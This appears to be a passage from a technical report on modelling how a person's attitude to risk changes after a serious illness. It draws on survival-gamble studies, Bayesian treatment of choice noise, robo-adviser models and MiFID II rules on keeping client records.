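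A similar study by Shafrin and colleagues (2017) asked how much average survival people would give up for a chance of living much longer. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot, 2023) reports that 65.5% of 84 lung cancer patients chose a therapy with variable survival, averaging 30 months, over one with fixed survival, compared with 40.8% of physicians. Patients preferred the variable therapy unless the fixed one offered at least 41.6 months, and physicians preferred it unless the fixed one offered at least 29 months.

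Shafrin and colleagues fitted the patients' choices with the utility function x^1.39, where x is survival time. In the notation used here, this is a gamma of −0.39, which means that the patients liked spread. Suppose the woman would live 12 months without treatment and can choose between a therapy that guarantees 30 months in total and one that gives an even chance of 12 or 48. The table shows what happens if a model uses the same gamma for money and survival:

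| Gamma | Coin toss (100 if she declines) | Riskier therapy (30 months if she declines) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.5, refuses | 19.2 months, refuses |
| −0.39 | 112.9, accepts | 32.1 months, accepts |

If she refuses the toss but chooses the riskier therapy, as many patients might, neither value of gamma predicts both choices. An assistant that learned a gamma of 2 from her finances would recommend the safer therapy. One that learned a gamma of −0.39 from her treatment choices would take far too much risk with her savings.

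Even among survival gambles, people do not simply prefer a wider or narrower spread of outcomes. *The Value of Hope in Cancer Care* (Hong, Bae and Yu, 2025) reports a survey of 426 cancer patients and 2,048 members of the public in South Korea. Participants compared treatments that all had an average survival of two years. One treatment guaranteed two years, while the others offered a 10% chance of surviving much longer and a 10% chance of dying sooner. The researchers adjusted survival for the remaining 80% of patients to keep the average at two years.

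| Best case (10%) | Worst case (10%) | Survival for the other 80% | Compared with a certain two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 year | about 13.5 months | preferred |
| 5 years | 3 months | about 22 months | less preferred |

Patients valued the spread in the first row at \$12,445, about twice the public's figure of \$5,985. These are averages, and Hong and colleagues found large differences between people. If most individuals had the same pattern as the averages, no single gamma could describe it, because a curve that bends downwards everywhere makes both treatments worse than certainty and one that bends upwards everywhere makes both better. People may want a chance of living a very long time but be unwilling to risk dying within months.

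Hong and colleagues also asked participants to imagine being five or 70 years old. For age five, the value of the first treatment's spread rose to \$51,103 among patients and \$35,609 among the public. For age 70, it was much lower. Average survival was two years in every case, so a short remaining life cannot explain the difference. People may care more about a chance of long survival when they would otherwise lose more years to the disease, or they may be more willing to gamble for a child. Either way, a model of survival choices needs to record age separately from life expectancy.

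### Whether hope is the same as liking risk

Peasgood, Mukuria and colleagues (2022) argue in *Should we consider including a value for 'hope' as an additional benefit* that there is only weak evidence that seriously ill people like risk. Some researchers treat a preference for the hopeful gamble as such evidence.

They object partly to how the studies presented the choices. As they describe it, Lakdawalla and colleagues' survey included a treatment more complicated than the even chance in the summary. Half of patients would live 13 months or less, 40% would live between 13 and 48 months, and 10% would live at least 48 months. No one could calculate the average from this description, because it gave no upper limit on survival for the last group. Respondents were told that the averages were equal, but they may have imagined a much better outcome for that group.

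People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Someone who treats a 10% chance of long survival as though it were 20% may choose the risky treatment because they think it offers a longer average life. They might choose differently after seeing the odds as a picture of 100 patients, while someone who prefers a wide spread of outcomes would not.

Studies that asked clearer questions have found less consistent support for risk-taking. Peasgood and colleagues cite a study by Reed and colleagues in which people with a history of cancer preferred a 5% or 10% chance of long survival to a treatment with the same expected survival, but preferred the other treatment when the chance was 20%. They also cite a study by Doctor and colleagues in which only 53% of the public were willing to give up average survival for a chance of a good outcome.

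A person can also choose the risky treatment for reasons other than liking risk. They may hope that a better drug will become available if they live long enough, expect to regret passing up the chance of a long life, or have a particular goal. If the woman wants to see her daughter graduate in two years, a guaranteed 18 months is too short, while an even chance of three more years gives her some hope of being there. She might still dislike risk in every other decision about her health.

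Peasgood and colleagues also distinguish hope as a feeling from hope as a preference for a certain range of outcomes. A patient might value feeling hopeful each day, but they could get this from religion, family or good mental health as well as from a risky treatment. Encouraging hope can do harm if it leads to disappointment.

These objections weaken the inference from one treatment choice to a general attitude to risk, but they do not show that the patients were mistaken or that the risky treatment was wrong for them. An assistant could address the objections by asking follow-up questions, for example whether the woman is waiting for a new drug or wants to live until a particular date.

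*The value of hope* (Hauber, Penrod and colleagues, 2020) found that patients with advanced lung cancer gave more weight to the chance of long survival than to expected survival, while physicians did the reverse. An assistant should therefore not infer a patient's preferences from a doctor's. It also should not assume that every patient wants the hopeful gamble, since nearly a quarter of those in Lakdawalla and colleagues' survey did not.

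### Where time belongs in the model

A preference model that accounts for remaining time needs separate entries for money and survival. It can store gamma for money and calculate the effects of time from the person's circumstances. A single coefficient is probably too simple for survival, so the model should record the best and worst outcomes the person considered, the probabilities of those outcomes, the person's age and any goal they were trying to reach.

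Time belongs in the decision problem when it changes the consequences of a choice. The problem should therefore include future earnings, the dates of large expenses, the ability to recover from a loss, the chance of dying before using the money, and the needs of heirs. If a model includes these correctly, it can predict, without changing the woman's gamma, that she will refuse the toss after her career ends.

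The model should include remaining time in the preference itself if her attitude to the same consequences still changes as that time shortens. For example, she may no longer want to spend any of her remaining months worrying about investments, even if she could easily afford a loss. Gamma should then depend on her own estimate of her remaining life, since that is what she is reacting to.

A preference can also depend on how far in the future a risk lies. *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty* (Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2014) describes people who are less averse to more distant risks. Such a person might accept a coin toss held next year but refuse the same toss tomorrow. This effect depends on when the gamble takes place, so a model should not confuse it with the effect of having less time to live.

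An assistant can tell the two explanations apart by asking the woman whether she would accept the toss if she had 200 in savings and no future earnings. If her gamma is still 2, she would accept, because the extra savings replace the earnings she lost. If she would still refuse, and has understood the question and made no error, her gamma is above about 2.66. Her lost earnings alone would then not explain her caution, and the assistant would have reason to look for another cause, such as a change in her attitude to risk.

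## Telling a changed attitude from noise

A system can't tell from one refusal whether the woman's attitude has changed or the refusal is choice noise, which is variation in choices caused by inattention, error or chance. It can distinguish the two by observing more choices, but only if its model allows attitudes to change and the choices are far enough apart to count as separate evidence.

### How a static model hides a change

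Suppose the woman has faced 20 tosses like the one in the running example. She accepted nine of the ten before her illness and one of the ten after it. (With a lambda of 0.89, these rates correspond to a rise in gamma from 1 to about 1.7.) A static model pools the ten acceptances and ten refusals and again predicts a 50% chance that she accepts the next toss, as though she chose at random.

More data of the same kind reduces the model's uncertainty without correcting its mistake. The standard error of the 50% estimate is about 11 percentage points after 20 choices and about 3.5 points after 200 choices in the same proportions.

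Varying the offers does not solve the problem. Before her illness, with a gamma of 1, she would risk losing 30 for an equal chance of winning more than 43. Afterwards, with a gamma of 2, she would take that risk only if she could win more than 75. She would therefore accept offers with a win between 43 and 75 before her illness and refuse the same offers afterwards. A static model would put her threshold somewhere between the two and treat the contradictions as noise.

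The static model ignores when she made each choice, so it would fit her choices equally well in any order. But nine of her ten acceptances came in the first half, and a random order would put at least nine there only about once in 1,800 times.

A model with a separate acceptance rate for each period makes her choices about 1,570 times as probable as the static model does. This comparison favors the two-rate model, because it has two rates to fit to the data and the static model has one. Averaging the probability each model gives her choices over all possible rates, instead of using the best-fitting ones, reduces the ratio to about 320, which is still strong evidence of a change.

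Having the date of her illness in advance helped the system tell a changed attitude from noise. If it had searched every possible date for the sharpest break, it would sometimes have found a large one in noise alone.

### How much one refusal should count

A system does not have to wait for 20 choices. It can start with a probability that the illness changed her attitude and update it after each choice. Suppose this prior probability is 20%. If her attitude has not changed, she refuses one toss in ten, and if it has, she refuses nine in ten. After one refusal, the probability of a change is

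0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Each further refusal multiplies the odds by nine if it is independent of the others. Two refusals raise the probability to 95%, and three raise it to about 99%.

The 20% prior is an assumption, and a lower one would also be reasonable. Panel studies found at most small average changes after illness, and Sahm attributed only about a quarter of the variation she could explain to things that change over time. With a prior of 5%, one refusal raises the probability to only 32%, but three raise it to 97%.

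The result also depends on how noisy her choices are. With lambda at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, she refuses the toss 23% of the time when gamma is 1 and 91% of the time when it is 2. One refusal then raises the probability that gamma is 2 from 20% to only 50%, so the toss is a fairly weak test.

A slightly better offer would be a stronger test. If the win were 60 instead of 50, she would refuse about 5% of the time with a gamma of 1 and 79% of the time with a gamma of 2. A single refusal would raise the probability of a change from 20% to 79%. A system that can choose its questions should look for offers she would clearly accept under one explanation and refuse under the other.

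### Refusals that share a cause

Three refusals in a week when a patient is frightened are not three independent observations. If she is waiting for a scan result, the same fear may have caused all of them, and they may give the system little evidence of what she will want in a month.

Suppose that one week in five is a frightened one, in which she refuses nine tosses in ten whatever her lasting attitude. In other weeks, she behaves as before. The table shows the probability that her lasting attitude has changed, starting from 20%:

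| What she does | Assuming independent choices | Allowing for frightened weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses once | 69% | 46% |
| Refuses three times in one week | 99% | 55% |
| Refuses ten times in one week | over 99.9% | 56% |
| Refuses once in each of three separate weeks | 99% | 91% |
| Refuses once, then accepts a month later | 20% | 10% |

Once the system accounts for the possibility that she is afraid for only a week, no number of refusals in the same week can raise the probability of a lasting change above 56%, because a lasting change and a week of fear make those refusals equally likely. Two refusals in separate weeks raise it to 75%, so asking ten times in one week would have annoyed her and taught the system less than asking once in each of two weeks.

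The last row shows why it helps to ask again. If the person accepts a month later, the probability falls to 10%, below its starting point, because fear now explains the earlier refusal.

It is hard to know how often people have such weeks, and the frequency probably varies from person to person. The system could use her choices before the illness to estimate how often she has them. If her refusals used to come in clusters, a new cluster is weak evidence of a lasting change.

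### How often people reverse their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's answers vary over a few days by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how long the patient had waited, how many years of life they would gain, whether they had committed violent crimes and how many children depended on them. Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

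The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. People departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Two answers from the same person disagree more often than that. For example, someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 32% of the time.

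People reversed their choices more often when the options were nearly equal by their own standards, when they considered more features, and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to answer. The logistic choice rule predicts the first of these results.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. They then divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

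| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

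These patterns suggest different causes. People in the first two groups may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and stopped reading the other features. A system should rely on their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend asking them for their reasons.

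The last group is also hard to interpret. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ from session to session even if the person's priorities stay the same. The researchers found that in this group the importance of different features shifted further with each session, but their measure adds up the changes since the start, so it can only rise. Some of these people may have changed their minds, and others may have answered carelessly.

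People with less stable answers were harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, although that model made more errors overall. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more time passed after training.

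The study was about allocating kidneys to strangers, and the participants took no risk themselves. People reversed their answers without needing a change in health or finances, so the study is mainly useful here as a warning about the baseline rate of reversals. If people go against their usual answer up to 20% of the time within two weeks, one reversal after an illness is unremarkable. The exact rates may not apply to decisions about money, which people might consider more carefully because they bear the consequences.

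### Noise that depends on the options

Many methods for filtering out errors in people's answers assume uniform noise, meaning every answer is equally likely to be wrong. But people make more mistakes on some choices than others, for example when two options look alike or a detail is easy to miss.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors depend on the options in this way. Their simulated robots learned to walk or run from a teacher's choices between pairs of short movement sequences. The teacher was a program that knew the right answer, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of its choices. Some reversals were random. Others affected pairs with similar movements, pairs with very different forces on the joints, or pairs between which the learning system was already unsure.

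The researchers then applied RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, robots learned less well with patterned errors than with random ones in 83% of the comparisons. The hardest errors to filter usually combined two patterns, such as when the movements were similar and the system was also unsure about them.

The results varied widely between tasks and types of error. When 20% of the answers were wrong, patterned errors were worse in fewer than half of the comparisons. Each result averaged only five runs, and the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. Still, RIME's filtering gave no reliable advantage, and in most tests at least one method without a filter did better.

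Some patterned errors did little harm. A small AI model acting as the teacher for a pole-balancing task got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly when the two images were nearly identical. The system still learned the task fairly well, but it failed when the same proportion of errors was random. Similarly, the woman's mistakes matter little to an assistant if the two offers are almost equal in value, but they matter more if she always misreads one kind of offer, such as those that quote losses as percentages.

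Filtering creates a further problem when attitudes can change. RIME keeps the answers that its current model predicts and reverses those that conflict most with its predictions. If the model was trained on the woman's earlier acceptances, her first refusals after her illness would conflict most. A filter of this kind could turn them into acceptances and so remove the evidence that she had changed. Li and colleagues did not test changing preferences, but this danger follows from how the filter works.

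A safer approach is to keep surprising choices and look for independent signs of error, such as her being unable to describe the offer in her own words. Response time alone is a poor guide. In the kidney study, slower answers were somewhat less consistent. But the people whose answers and fitted models were both least stable responded faster than those whose answers varied while their fitted models stayed stable.

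### Models that follow risk aversion over time

Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, face a version of this problem because they have to learn how much risk a client wants from a few imperfect answers. Researchers have proposed several models for this, which differ in what they allow to change.

*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes an adviser that learns by watching a client choose between portfolios. In each period, it can pick a portfolio itself or ask the client to pick one, which takes the client's time. From each choice, the adviser calculates the level of risk aversion that would make the chosen portfolio best. The client sometimes chooses as though she were more or less risk-averse than she is, but these errors cancel out on average. The adviser therefore averages the calculated levels, and stops asking once it has enough choices.

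The number of choices the adviser needs depends on how consistent the person is. In the worked example, risk aversion can range from 2.2 to 8.3, and a choice can be off by up to 3 in either direction. With errors that large, the adviser would need about 50 choices, or roughly four years of monthly questions, to be 95% sure that its estimate is within 0.5 of the true value.

The model allows risk aversion to differ between calm and volatile markets but assumes it stays constant for life within each, so it treats any other variation as error. If the woman's gamma had been 1 for ten choices and then rose to 2, a simple average would need 90 more choices to reach 1.9, and an adviser that had already stopped asking would miss the change. A developer could add illness as another state with its own average, but the adviser would have to start learning her risk aversion again at a time when she may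 have little patience for questions.

Another option is to give recent choices more weight, as in a method by Son and colleagues that Keswani and colleagues discuss. If each new choice contributes 10% of the updated estimate, the estimate reaches 1.9 after 22 choices instead of 90. However, it never becomes more precise than a simple average of 19 choices, even if her attitude stays the same for decades.

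In *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019), Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou let risk aversion itself move. They write it as a product of three parts:

risk aversion = time trend × personal component × effect of the economy

The time trend can represent caution that grows with age, and the last component represents greater caution during recessions. The adviser can track both without contacting the client. The personal component changes at random times for reasons the adviser cannot see, so the adviser has to ask the client.

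Illness belongs in the personal component. Suppose the woman reported a gamma of 1 last spring, and a recession normally raises risk aversion by 20%. If a recession began, the adviser would raise its estimate to 1.2 without consulting her. The estimate would not reflect a further change caused by her illness until the adviser next spoke to her.

Her answer then might also be wrong. In the model, clients overstate their risk aversion when the market has done worse than expected and understate it when the market has done better. Recent returns change what they report but not their true risk aversion. The model therefore separates lasting attitudes from moods, but only from moods caused by recent returns. A frightening scan result would have to be added as another source of bias, and the adviser cannot look up scan results as it can share prices.

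In the newest of these models, from Wang and Wong's *PreFER* (2026), the client scores one recommendation at a time. The adviser might describe an investment's possible gains and losses and their probabilities, and the client would say how well it suits her and whether it is too cautious or too bold. The adviser adjusts its estimate and tries again until her score is high enough. It then uses what it has learned to make new recommendations as the market changes, and can ask her for more scores later.

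Wang and Wong prove that, for a simple class of utility functions, one error-free score is enough to identify her risk aversion if she also says in which direction the recommendation is wrong. If her scores contain errors, the probability that she finds a recommendation acceptable approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows. But if she gives many scores in one evening when she is frightened, the adviser might arrive at a recommendation that suits her only that evening.

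Their main results also use exponential utility, under which background risks don't affect choice. If she scored an investment as too bold because her medical costs were uncertain, such a model could fit her score only by raising its estimate of her risk aversion.

### How often to ask

An adviser who asks more often detects changes in a client's risk attitude sooner, but in Capponi and colleagues' model the answers are also more biased, because clients react to how the market has done since the adviser last asked. Over one month, returns can easily be far above or below expectations. Over a longer period, good and bad months tend to cancel out, so the average return is usually closer to what clients expected.

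They measure the result by the average percentage gap between the client's true risk tolerance (the inverse of risk aversion) and the adviser's estimate. If the adviser asks every n months, the gap is approximately

gap ≈ √(2/π) × [(1 − m) × b/√n + m × √(b²/n + s²)]

Here b is the bias from a typical month's market surprise, and s is the typical size of a personal change. The average chance that a personal change has happened since the last question is m = p(n − 1)/2, where p is the chance of one in any month. As n grows, the bias shrinks and m increases.

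In one of their examples, p is 5%, s is 0.64 and b is about 0.23. These settings give:

| Months between questions | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

Asking every four months is best, and asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. The best interval would fall to three months if personal changes were twice as likely, and rise to seven if the client were twice as sensitive to the market. With no bias, the adviser should ask as often as it can.

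The robo-adviser Wealthfront let clients change their risk score only once a month and encouraged those who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager, according to a rule quoted by Capponi and colleagues. Such a rule protects people who panic when markets fall, but it could also exclude someone whose health changes several times in a year.

The benefit of waiting depends on the model's assumption that a client who last spoke to the adviser a year ago responds to the whole year's returns. If she instead responds to last week's news, her answer is equally biased whether the adviser asks monthly or yearly, and waiting only makes the adviser's information older.

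A fixed timetable also makes no use of events the assistant may know about. A diagnosis, the end of treatment or a return to work makes a personal change more likely, so each is a good reason to ask. But her answer may also be most affected by fear or relief at that point, so the assistant could ask soon after the event, treat the answer as provisional, and ask again some weeks later. In the frightened-weeks example, the second answer would move the probability of a lasting change from 46% to either 75% or 10%.

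### Choosing a way to ask

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare what a system can learn about risk attitudes from people's descriptions of themselves, their observed behavior, and their hypothetical choices. For the hypothetical choices, people may work through a list like Holt and Laury's, choose between randomly paired lotteries, or pick one lottery from a set that runs from safe to risky. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones.

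Even methods of the same kind can give different results. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment by Yook and Everett in which the same investors completed six standard risk questionnaires, and scores on the different questionnaires had low correlations. They also cite Holt and Laury's finding that people take more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

To detect a change, a system needs to use the same method each time. If a questionnaire always makes the woman look bolder than she is, the error largely cancels when the system compares her score this year with last year's. If the system used hypothetical lotteries before her illness and real investments after it, she would seem to become more cautious even if her attitude to risk had not changed.

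The main methods have different strengths for this purpose:

| Method | Advantage | Main risk when looking for change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating from 0 to 10 | Quick and easy to repeat | She may think of different risks when she is ill |
| Hypothetical lotteries | Same odds and stakes every time | She may answer carelessly or more boldly than she would act |
| Choosing a portfolio | Close to the real decision | The choice also reflects her finances and view of the market |
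| Scoring a recommendation | Needs no technical knowledge | Her standard for a good score may shift |
| Observed behaviour | Real consequences, no extra effort | Her circumstances and the available options change too |

No row is best for every purpose. An assistant could observe her ordinary choices to notice that something may have changed, then repeat a short set of fixed questions to find out what. It should keep the wording the same, since new wording alone could change her answers.

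When a method is noisy, only a large difference between two scores is good evidence that a person's attitude has changed. The typical error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the error in either score, if the two scores have independent errors of the same typical size. When someone's self-rating normally moves by one point from month to month, a one-point fall after a diagnosis is little evidence of a changed attitude.

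### Questions that separate the explanations

Even a reliable refusal can have more than one cause. To separate them, an assistant can ask hypothetical questions that each change one feature of her situation, and see whether her answer changes. For example, it could ask whether she would accept the toss if insurance fixed her medical costs at their expected level, or if she had a secure income worth another 100 in total. It could also repeat the original offer in a month.

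The table gives the answers that each explanation predicts if she makes no further errors:

| Why she refused | If her costs were insured | If she had a secure income | If asked again in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more cautious (gamma now 4) | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Somewhat more cautious (gamma was 1, now 2) | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Lost her future earnings (gamma always 2) | refuses | accepts | refuses |
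| Has uncertain costs of ±50 (gamma always 1) | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Made a mistake or was briefly afraid (gamma always 1) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last column applies only if her finances stay the same for the month. If her final medical bill arrives in the meantime, someone in the fourth row would accept as well, and the assistant could wrongly conclude that a bad mood had passed when in fact a financial risk had ended.

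The insurance and income questions work best in the same conversation as the original offer. She then answers all three in the same mood, so a difference between her answers is more likely to come from the circumstances she was asked to imagine. The repeated offer keeps her circumstances the same but gives her mood time to change.

People are bolder in hypothetical choices than in real ones, which could distort the results. If a woman refused a real coin toss but says she would accept it if insurance covered her medical costs, she may be accepting only because the choice is hypothetical. The assistant should therefore also ask whether she would accept the original toss, without insurance, as a hypothetical. If she would, her answer about insurance is only weak evidence that medical costs made her refuse.

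She might also refuse because she now gives more weight to the worst case. The assistant could test this by offering the toss at a tenth of its size. She would accept the smaller toss if her gamma were 2, but might refuse it if she gave more weight to the worst case.

Asking for her reasons can narrow the possibilities faster than offering her a long series of gambles. If she says she is waiting for a hospital bill, the assistant can start with the insurance question. But people do not always know why they made a choice, so the assistant should check whether her answers fit the reason she gives.

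Questions about her present choices cannot separate the second and third rows of the table. In both, she now has a gamma of 2, savings of 100 and no future earnings, so her answers would be the same. If she was already living on her savings when she accepted the first toss, then, unless she made an error, her gamma was below 1.34 at the time and her attitude has since changed. If she still expected to earn another 100, a gamma of 2 explains both choices. The assistant can tell which is true only if it knows what she expected to earn when she accepted the first toss.

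## What to keep on record and when it expires

An assistant can interpret the woman's refusal only if it recorded her circumstances when she accepted the first toss. What it records therefore limits which mistakes it can correct later.

### Three forms of record

The simplest record is a single number, such as a gamma or a risk score, and automated investment services mostly use one. According to Capponi and colleagues, the services' algorithms usually hold a client's risk coefficient constant and recalculate the portfolio only when the client's profile changes. Wealthfront gives each client a score from 0.5 to 10, in half-point steps, based on age, income, net worth and personal risk tolerance. If the woman's score fell from 7 to 5, the score alone would not show whether she had lost income or become more cautious. Wealthfront does collect that information, because its questions assess willingness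 to take risk separately from the ability to take it, according to its *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?*

A system can instead store a function that predicts her choices from her health, circumstances and remaining time, so the prediction changes when one of these does. Or it can keep her dated choices and statements, and work out a number or a function from them whenever it needs one.

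Suppose her gamma has been 1 all along, and she refused the toss because her medical costs might be 50 higher or lower than expected. The table shows what different records, all made during her illness, predict if someone offers her the toss again:

| Record | Insured, still ill | Recovered, costs still uncertain | Recovered, costs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number (gamma 1.75) | refuses | refuses | refuses |
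| Function of health (gamma 1.75 when ill, 1 when well) | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Function of costs (gamma 1, plus the costs while they last) | accepts | refuses | accepts |
| What she would do | accepts | refuses | accepts |

The single number is wrong as soon as the uncertainty ends. A developer who checked the function of health only after she had recovered and paid her bills would think it worked, because its prediction is right by then. But a function can adjust only for the causes its developer included.

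It also needs a rule for recovery. If illness really had raised her gamma to 2, a system that calculated gamma from her current health would return it to 1 as soon as her doctors declared her well. But in the German panel study, the extra caution after a health shock lasted for at least four years on average, so the system should ask her before assuming her old attitude has returned.

The system needs a model to make predictions from the dated choices, but keeping them lets it correct that model later. If she mentions in the autumn that she was worried about a hospital bill in March, the system can add the bill to its calculations and estimate her gamma again. It cannot do this if it kept only the estimate of 1.75. A list of her acceptances and refusals would not help much without a record of her savings, earnings and bills.

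The best approach is probably to keep dated records of a person's choices, use them to calculate how the person's risk attitude varies with health and remaining time, and treat any single number as temporary. This is also the most intrusive approach, so each record should hold only what the system needs to interpret the choice.

### A usable entry

Each entry needs to state which kind of risk it covers, because a person's attitude to one kind is a poor guide to their attitude to others. Money, treatment and daily safety should have separate entries. The woman might refuse the coin toss, choose the riskier of two therapies, and stop climbing ladders.

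The record also needs to separate what she said or did from what the system inferred. She can easily confirm that she refused an offer, but she cannot check a gamma of 2 unless the system translates it. The system could tell her that it estimates she would risk losing 30 on a coin flip only if she stood to win more than 75, and ask whether that sounds right.

Suppose she refused the toss on 12 March, a week before a scan, and has not said whether her insurance covers her care. The assistant considers three explanations. Before her refusal, it gives a probability of 50% to her attitude being unchanged and her costs fixed, 30% to her attitude being unchanged but her costs uncertain by 50, and 20% to her gamma having risen to 2 with her costs fixed. These starting probabilities are assumptions. With lambda at 0.5, she would refuse about 23%, 81% and 91% of the time respectively, so her refusal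 changes the probabilities to those in this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Money only |
| Date | 12 March 2026 |
| Choice (observed) | Refused an even chance of +50 or −30 |
| Circumstances (stated) | Savings of 100, no expected earnings, scan on 19 March |
| Not known | Whether her insurance fixes the cost of her care |
| Explanation (inferred) | Uncertain costs 45%, changed attitude 34%, error or passing fear 21% |
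| Confidence | Low: one choice, made a week before a scan |
| Ask again | Three weeks after the scan, when her costs or earnings change, and before any decision that could lose her more than 10 |
| Expires | 12 June 2026 |

If she later mentions that her policy has fixed her costs since January, the system can rule out the first explanation without asking her about another gamble. The probability that her attitude has changed rises to 62%, and the probability of an error or passing fear rises to 38%. The system should then give more weight to her answer after the scan, because it could distinguish between these two explanations.

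The triggers in the entry follow from the explanations. Fear may pass after the scan, and uncertainty about costs ends with a final bill or a new policy. A changed attitude to risk has no similar endpoint, so the entry also needs an expiry date.

### When an entry expires

The woman's refusal on 12 March will always be a fact about that day, but it becomes a weaker guide to what she wants now. In one of Capponi and colleagues' examples, a client has a 5% chance of a personal change in risk attitude in any month. The probability that no change has happened after n months is then 0.95ⁿ. If the chance were 10% a month, as it might be during treatment, the probability would fall faster:

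| Months since the entry | 5% chance of change a month | 10% chance of change a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 6 | 74% | 53% |
| 12 | 54% | 28% |

One entry can therefore expire at different times for different uses. An assistant choosing which offers to show her might accept a little better than an even chance that her attitude is the same, which would let it rely on the entry for a year at the lower rate. Before selling her shares, which could be costly to reverse, it might require a 90% chance and ask her again after two months. These figures assume that the entry was right to begin with, so an uncertain entry should expire sooner.

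An event can make an entry useless before its expiry date. When a user is diagnosed with an illness, the assistant should check everything it recorded about her attitude to money before the illness. If she recovers, it should also check the entries it made while she was ill.

When an entry expires, the assistant should become less certain about her attitude to risk, not go back to the gamma it recorded before her illness, which is even older. Her earlier choices are still useful because they show how often she reversed a decision when nothing had changed. The assistant can keep them but delete details it no longer needs, such as the date of the scan.

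### What investment firms record

European law requires investment firms to keep some of this information. The main rules are in MiFID II, the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments. Article 25, as published by Better Regulation, requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio to find out the client's risk tolerance, ability to bear losses, knowledge and experience.

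A delegated regulation sets out the details, and the UK retained its section on the *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* with changed cross-references. Where relevant, firms must ask about income, assets, regular commitments and how long the client wants to hold the investment. This keeps willingness, capacity and time separate, as the specimen entry does. A firm that does not obtain the required information must not recommend anything, and using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility.

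Firms with a continuing client relationship must keep the information up to date, and those that provide periodic assessments must review their recommendations at least once a year. Between reviews, a firm may rely on what the client told it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is "manifestly out of date". If the woman tells her adviser that illness has ended her career, her old profile surely meets that description, but if she says nothing, the firm could keep relying on last year's answers until the next review.

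*Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how firms should apply these rules. It recommends asking clients how large a loss they would accept over a given period, instead of whether they feel comfortable with risk. It gives reaching retirement age as an example of an event that might trigger an update. Its examples of relevant personal information include marital status, family, age, employment and the need for ready cash, but not health, although illness can affect several of these.

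ESMA also wants firms to look for profiles that change too often, or just before a recommended investment, because a salesperson may have encouraged the client to change their answers. A client's honest answers could follow the same pattern if they report a diagnosis one week and a reassuring scan the next. Recording the event that led to each change would help a reviewer tell honest changes from encouraged ones.

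Amendments to MiFID II would limit these assessments to necessary information and require firms to give clients, on request, the information they collected, according to the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026). The Commission expects the amendments to apply from July 2029, if the final votes planned for late 2026 go ahead. The woman could then ask for her record and notice that a firm still has her salary on file.

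### Limits on changing a score

Wealthfront's stated limit of one risk-score change a month addresses a different problem. In a post from about 2015, Wealthfront explained that clients tend to raise their scores after markets rise and lower them after markets fall, and reported that this pattern was statistically significant among its own clients. Someone who does this buys shares after prices rise and sells them after prices fall. The limit still lets people do this once, but it stops them from reacting to every week's news.

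The limit would also apply to changes prompted by a diagnosis, which has nothing to do with the market. If the woman lowered her score on the evening of her diagnosis and regretted it a week later, she would have to wait to reverse the change. If she had already changed her score that month for another reason, she could not lower it until the next month.

Wealthfront's 2026 guidance still discourages frequent changes but does not mention the monthly limit. It lists three good reasons to consider a new score: a life change that significantly alters a client's expenses, a large shift in income, and a large shift in liquid net worth. All three concern how much risk the client can afford. The list does not cover a client whose illness leaves her finances intact but makes her less willing to take risks.

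Revolut, a financial app, also lets users of its robo-adviser change their model portfolio only once a month, and never to one riskier than it recommended. This protects people from taking too much risk on impulse. But someone who completed the questionnaire while frightened could get a recommendation that is too cautious and be unable to choose a riskier portfolio.

The practices have different costs for someone who has just received a diagnosis:

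| Practice | What it guards against | Cost after a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Review at least once a year | Advice based on old answers | Answers from before the illness may stand for months |
| More frequent updates for riskier profiles | Clients holding more risk than suits them | If she becomes cautious while ill, the firm may take longer to notice her recovery |
| Check on repeated changes | Salespeople influencing clients' answers | Honest changes may lead to a review |
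| One change a month | Reacting to short-term market movements | She may be unable to correct a hasty decision |

A service could keep most of the protection by limiting trades but not updates to the record. The woman could report a change whenever she liked, and the service could wait a week before selling anything in response.

### What AI assistants remember

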